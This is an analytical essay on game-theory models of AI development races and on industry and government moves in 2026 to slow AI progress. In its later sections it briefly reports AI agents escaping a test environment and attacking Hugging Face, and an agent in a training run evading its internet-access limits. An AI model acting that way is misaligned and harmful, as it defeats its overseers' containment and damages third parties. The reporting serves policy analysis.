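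If a fast winner has a 10% chance of causing an accident, the race changes from one game to the other when an accident costs $40 billion. If the players believe accidents are likelier, the change comes at a lower cost. At a 25% chance, $10 billion is enough. A smaller prize for winning also lowers the cost needed. If the loser kept $4 billion of the $10 billion market, a $4 billion accident would be enough at the 10% risk.

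The developers will both go slow only if each believes an accident would be costly enough. If A thinks an accident would cost $50 billion and B thinks it would cost $10 billion, B goes fast whatever A does. A can see this, so it goes fast as well. Evidence about accident risk that convinces B would therefore do more good than another promise to go slow.

Company leaders have described their position as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause that all his rivals joined, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. They may well have meant it, but a developer in the first table would also gain by saying this, since it does best when its rival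 is careful.

Some models' conclusions depend mostly on how they define the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race between states as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula omits accidents, so a state that pauses can only lose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers who always race earn 68 each if they avoid an accident, while two who are always safe earn 59 each. Unless racing carries more than a 13% risk of losing everything, both prefer the race, so they have nothing to negotiate.

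### More teams, more danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out an early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

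Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

If *μ* and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If *e* is 0.5 instead, two teams both choose full safety.

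In this example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams learn each other's capabilities, because teams that know they are close cut more corners. But the teams choose only once, so they can't respond to each other's choices. The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than its worst enemy winning, which makes caution less attractive than it would be if the disaster could kill everyone.

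### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that last assumption. Two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, with terrible results for both. The researchers base this figure on surveys of AI experts. They measure the harm from losing control against the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

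The appendix gives formulas for two thresholds. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does. The formulas give these costs for two equally capable states.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, racing gives a big advantage | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, racing gives a smaller advantage | 0.8 | 2.2 |
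| Loser keeps 30% of the value, racing gives a big advantage | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The second row assumes more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, so racing raises the chance only to 68%. Below the lower threshold, both states race, and for equal states this is a prisoner's dilemma. Between the thresholds, they play an assurance game. Above the higher threshold, each would pause without an agreement.

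Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction will put its cost far above 1.6, so a moratorium could be in both states' interest. But when both states pause in the model, one of them still gets superintelligence safely and collects the whole prize. A real moratorium would delay the prize or give it up. If the delay halved the prize's value to the states, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 3.6.

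Agreement is also harder when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states raced or both paused, and the cost of losing control is 2. The leader then prefers to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing alone, and it will do so unless the cost of losing control is above 3.7.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, the founding of government AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not where the leaders of two rival states would place themselves in the table.

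### Racing, stopping and pacing

Developers make choices throughout the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on the more advanced firm.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, self-interest limits the race without a treaty. Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 30% if its rival stood still. Once the risk of disaster passes 30% a year, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival also stops. It knows the rival will see this and have the same reason to stop, so neither goes further. But most people would want the firms to stop long before the risk reached 30% a year.

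The limit depends on firms learning of each other's decisions quickly and reliably. If they learn too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Such equilibria also exist when each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can go. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above the level safety research has reached. In the cooperative equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety level, then pauses until its rival or the safety research catches up. From then on, both firms advance only as fast as safety research does. Fudenberg and Koh call this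 pacing.

Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves at half that speed. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the safety level. If both firms pace, each gives up half of their joint growth of 10%, or 5% a year. If only one firm paces, it gives up half of its own 20%, or 10% a year. These two figures mark the boundaries:

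- If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms race, and both earn more than they would by pacing.
- If it is between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.
- If it is above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, so talks and promises could bring them to the better equilibrium. Below 5%, talks are useless, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but here the reason is that both firms want to race. They count only their own lost profits, and the other people a disaster would harm have no say in the decision.

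Secrecy narrows the middle range, because a firm could race for a while before its rival noticed. Companies usually have better systems inside their laboratories than the ones they sell. If the risk is 6% a year and firms discount future profits by 15% a year, the paper's formula implies that pacing can last if progress stays hidden for no more than about two years. If the risk is 5.5%, the limit is one year. If everything happened ten times as fast, the two-year limit would fall to about eleven weeks. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting in an outside evaluator.

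### Free negotiation and too much automation

These models have only two players, who can watch and respond to each other. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies a race among many firms to replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps the wages it saves, but laid-off workers spend less, and all the firms in the industry share the lost sales.

In one example with seven firms, replacing a worker saves 70% of a wage, before integration costs that rise with each task automated, and lowers the industry's sales by 35% of a wage. A firm bears only a seventh of the sales lost when it replaces a worker, or 5% of a wage. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, whatever the others do, although all seven would earn the most if each stopped at 35%.

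Suppose seven firms agree to automate 35% of their tasks. If one leaves, it goes back to 65%, and the other six respond by moving to 40%. The firm that left now gains about 50% more from automation than it did before. The profit formula has the same form as the payoffs in the standard treaty model, with forgone automation in place of pollution cuts. An agreement can therefore hold with at most three members, who would automate 55% of their tasks instead of 65%.

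Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle to a binding agreement between firms is "incentive compatibility, not transaction costs". This is right if transaction costs are only the costs of negotiating. But one reason they give for why firms can't make such an agreement is that rivals can't observe how much a firm has automated, which is a monitoring cost and so a transaction cost in the wide sense. They propose taxing each automated task at 30% of a wage. This depends on a tax authority that can demand records and make every firm pay, including those that would never have joined an agreement.

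The result also depends on what happens to the workers. If they found better-paid jobs, sales would rise instead of falling, and firms would automate too little.

### Promises that depend on other promises

The strongest case that AI could help goes beyond cheaper talk. Software might make commitments that are conditional and that others can check.

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each submits a program to play for it and each program can read the other's text before choosing. One such program is "If the other program is identical to this one, be careful. Otherwise, be fast." If both developers in the first table submit it, each gets 5. If one submits anything else, the other will be fast and the first will get at most 3.5, so neither gains by switching.

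A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle, because it defects against a rival whose text differs by a single space. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less strict program. It cooperates unconditionally a small fraction of the time, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. The occasional unconditional cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

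People can also make conditional promises without submitting programs, but the promises can be circular. If A promises to do whatever B does and B promises to do whatever A does, they keep both promises whether both develop carefully or both develop fast. If B instead promises to do the opposite of A, they cannot both keep their promises. In 2010 Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet constructed a set of commitment devices that always produces a definite result. They proved that in any two-player game, such devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Each player remains free to play without a device.

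A company is harder to bind than a program, since its managers can change their minds. But AI development runs on specialised chips, which can be designed so that software controls them. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers discussed chips that need a licence to keep operating. Two developers could, in principle, make each renewal of one's licence depend on a successful inspection of the other.

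### What an inspector would have to see

Inspection can replace trust in an assurance game, because A only needs to know that B is being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, A gains by cheating if it knows that B is being careful, so inspection has to come with a response to cheating. Suppose that a developer in the first table goes fast, and that inspectors catch it with probability *d*, early enough for its rival to go fast too. Its expected payoff is then 8 − 4.5*d*, which is less than the 5 it gets by being careful if *d* is more than two-thirds. Inspection could therefore work without being perfect, but only if it catches cheats before they win.

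Large training runs are probably the easiest thing to check, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record fragments of what they are training, so that inspectors could compare a sample with the developer's own account. Sampling works well on chips that inspectors know about. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips would include at least one from that run 95% of the time.

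Inspectors would also need to find undeclared chips and distinguish training from serving customers, since both can run on the same machines. They would need to know how capable a company's unreleased models were and whether it had done the safety work it promised. Better methods can make a model more capable without a larger training run, and researchers can test some of them on few chips. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary single-author paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons, partly because its civilian and military uses can't be separated.

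Companies and governments will also resist showing their secrets to people who might pass them on. A human inspector can't forget a rival's training method, but an AI inspector could read everything, report only whether the company had kept its promise, and then be deleted. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, whoever built it, and the machine it ran on.

An inspector's report might also be safer if it revealed only whether a developer was careful, and not how far ahead it was, because teams in Armstrong's model take more risks when they learn how close their rivals are. For pacing, though, firms need to know each other's capability to detect a secret race.

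### A developer that takes no part

Tennenholtz's programs can read only the programs that players submit, and Kalai's devices bind only the players who use them. Both can affect a developer that declines to take part, but only through how the participants respond. In the first table their response is enough, because a developer that refuses gets 3.5 against a fast rival instead of 5.

It is not enough when one side is far behind. In the earlier example from Roussel's model, the leader wins 90% of the time if both states make the same choice. A safe win is worth 1, and losing control lowers the payoff by 2. The table shows each state's payoff.

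| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Only the laggard races | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Both race | 0.47 | −0.22 |

If the leader bound itself to race unless the laggard paused, the laggard would do better to pause. But if the laggard has already made clear that it will race and ignore any offers, the leader does better to pause than to bind itself to race. The outcome then depends on who commits first, and faster software helps both sides commit quickly. With many parties, each developer is also tempted to stay free while the others commit, just as people are tempted to skip the meeting about the flood wall.

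The participants could deter the laggard with less harm to themselves by refusing to sell chips to any developer that won't accept inspection. A state that is behind in AI may need chips that the leader or its allies make, and the penalty would work until that state learned to make its own.

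## What AI companies and governments agreed and did in 2026

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down once each can see that the other has. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies publicly called for something similar. They agreed on the idea within hours, and two of the companies slowed some of their work on their own. But by early December, no agreement or federal law required any of them to keep a slower pace.

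### A promise that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. In it, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. What remained of the promise therefore applied mainly when Anthropic was far enough ahead to lose little by pausing.

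Bargaining costs can't explain this retreat, because Anthropic had already written its promise and needed nobody's consent to keep it. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blames a coordination problem rather than a lack of goodwill.

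Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. The offer resembles a conditional commitment with the strictest possible minimum participation rule, but it was not binding. The blogger argued in June that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival would always refuse.

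In July, senior employees of several leading companies asked governments, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani 2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They could have said this in a prisoner's dilemma or in an assurance game where they doubted that their rivals would slow down too.

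### The replies of 12 September

The chief executives joined in on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors, which he said had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second was an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

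He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

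Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would let in evaluators too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then added that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

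Four rivals found one another and agreed in principle in less than a day, so bargaining in the narrow sense took almost no effort at this stage. But nobody had drafted any terms, and a chief executive gives up very little by posting that everyone should slow down.

The first step binds only Anthropic, while the other two would also bind its competitors. *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (Il Foglio, 2026) points out that admitting evaluators requires Anthropic to spend money and give up some secrecy and freedom of action, which makes the commitment credible. OpenAI's decision to match this step needed no contract and is the closest thing in this record to a deal that worked.

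Keeping the promise has been harder. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That averages $200 million a year, which gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

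### An agreement the law may forbid

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, which many reports call xAI. They claim that the replies of 12 September were part of an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make their subscriptions worth less. Huamani reports that they object only to the "shortcut" of slowing down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. SpaceXAI invoked arbitration to get out of the joint case (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November a judge refused to separate it from the others (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not settle whether the companies had agreed on anything.

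The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, and that the existing protection for joint research covers only part of the risk. Amodei had already asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

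Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law already lets AI companies do together, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made legal trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists look first at whether output falls. He thinks they could have announced joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow. Roger Alford, a law professor and former second in command of the same division, sees a danger in companies agreeing to leave safety measures out. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for a similar pact, in which they agreed not to clean exhaust fumes better than the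 law required.

US officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption for AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Antitrust division head Stanley Woodward offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His division is also considering new guidance. A 2014 policy statement already lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

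Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI needed no antitrust exemption to begin the work, and that its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. So antitrust law did not stop the companies from talking about safety, but it may well have stopped them from talking about speed, and Amodei's second step requires a pact on speed.

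This legal risk adds to the cost of bargaining, since every draft needs lawyers and a losing defendant pays three times the damage. Cheaper negotiation by AI agents would not reduce the risk, because the agents' messages would be evidence. The law also affects enforcement. A flood-wall contract holds because a court will make each farm pay. If a slowdown pact is illegal, no court will enforce it against a member that breaks it, and customers can sue the members that keep it. A waiver would remove the legal penalty for agreeing, but it would not add a penalty for racing.

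### One page signed at the White House

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign.

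The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. None of the four controls limits how fast a company may develop AI.

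Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had not endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, yet he signed the accord and welcomed it as a "significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord left out the question of a slowdown, so executives who disagreed about it could all sign. Free riding would lead to a shallow agreement with many members, but so would the need for Trump's consent, because he opposed a slowdown, and we can't tell from the accord which mattered more.

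### Fourteen days alone, ninety days by law

On 30 November, eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he set out five principles for a federal law and described the steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The company had moved the start of pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January for its next model, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its behaviour. Smaller research projects continued.

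The table compares what Amodei wants the law to require with what Anthropic does now. It draws on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Mowshowitz.

| | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before public release, new training runs and internal use | Writes and publishes its own risk reports |
| Testing and audits | By a public body or one it approves, with power to block a model | Tests its models and decides for itself |
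| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access at every leading company | Has let some in, with less access than it promised |
| Wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Safety standards that rise with capability | Regulators could stop training or release | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks, until satisfied |

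Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait it wants for everyone. Similarly, in the standard treaty model, a country cuts a little by itself and much more when all the others are bound. The comparison is loose, because Amodei describes the 14 days as a first step. He wants a law because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as The American Conservative quotes from his September essay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in the second essay he called law the only way to get everyone to comply.

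Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see training start. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because the company had already mentioned one of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the best outside assurance about the delay came from a law that protects investors.

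Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan site, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The article also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had endorsed the first essay. Google may have trained them before September, so the releases don't prove that it ignored the call, but they do show that Anthropic could infer little from a rival's endorsement about what that rival would do next.

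OpenAI answered within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limit would rise in steps as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of each step before moving up to it. They want the whole industry to follow the same rules, because a careful company would otherwise lose out to careless ones. UA.News notes that they don't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

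Their plan also needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (a lower score is better). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate it differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in sixteen. The first treats the word as one piece, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The second splits the word into two pieces and gives each a probability of one in four, so its perplexity is 4, although its prediction is no better. A limit on perplexity would need an agreed test and somebody to run it.

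### Pausing without an agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed down without waiting for others. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic kept its Mythos model back from February to June. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches.

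A company in a simple prisoner's dilemma would never do this, and these pauses needed no bargaining either. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes an explanation from Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. In a reply to Amodei and Altman that began with "go ahead", he wrote that their companies set the pace, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they also have selfish reasons to slow down, because they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. Zuckerberg similarly argued that a company has every incentive to fix its models because nobody will buy a dangerous product.

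Self-interest probably explains much of what OpenAI did after its agents attacked another company, but it is a weaker safeguard against the disaster that Amodei fears. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no reason to guard fully against damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, most of which would fall on other people. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

Even at the front, two companies a few months apart each risk losing their place by stopping alone. Sacks told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but the subscribers argue in their lawsuit that this kind of agreement is illegal.

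His sharper charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He says METR, the research group Amodei suggested as an evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the economic case that a constraint Anthropic accepts becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on rivals who find it harder to bear. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

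The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while this argument is taking place in public. The motives are hard to separate, because a company that feared disaster and one that feared competition would both ask for a law that binds everyone. The details of the law matter more than the motives. Amodei says states should be free to go further than a federal law, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. However, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted was leaked in October, and UA.News reports that an Anthropic lobbyist promised revisions, including to the part on whether federal rules override state ones.

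### Governments and developers outside the deal

The companies need Congress and, in practice, the president to pass a law. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That makes his government a holdout over both the law and the waiver. A shorter or easier negotiation would not have changed his view that the United States gains by racing, though he might have agreed to a slowdown if China had.

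China and the United States agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which Washington announced after Trump met Xi Jinping in September. Another exchange is due by November. Neither measure requires much of either side. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that if the United States paused and China didn't, Chinese models would catch up with American ones, eventually overtake them, and become the source of the danger. Amodei hopes that slowing down could delay dangerous levels of capability by "an extra year or two", but he estimates the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. If China kept its present pace, it would reach those levels first, though it might slow down too, since some Chinese progress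 may depend on copying American models.

Developers who publish their models' weights are the other likely outsiders. Anyone can download and run such a model, and no regulator can recall the copies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A law that made the leaders wait 90 days and exempted everyone behind them could cut that gap to about one month. Amodei's proposed law would cover companies at or near the frontier, probably including Meta, but an American law can't force a developer in another country to keep its weights private.

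Amodei wants to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China while negotiating with it. The restrictions may protect the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but they are a poor way to persuade China to slow down too. If China would face the same restrictions either way, they would give it no reason to slow down. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country outside the treaty could escape the trade ban by meeting the treaty's limits.
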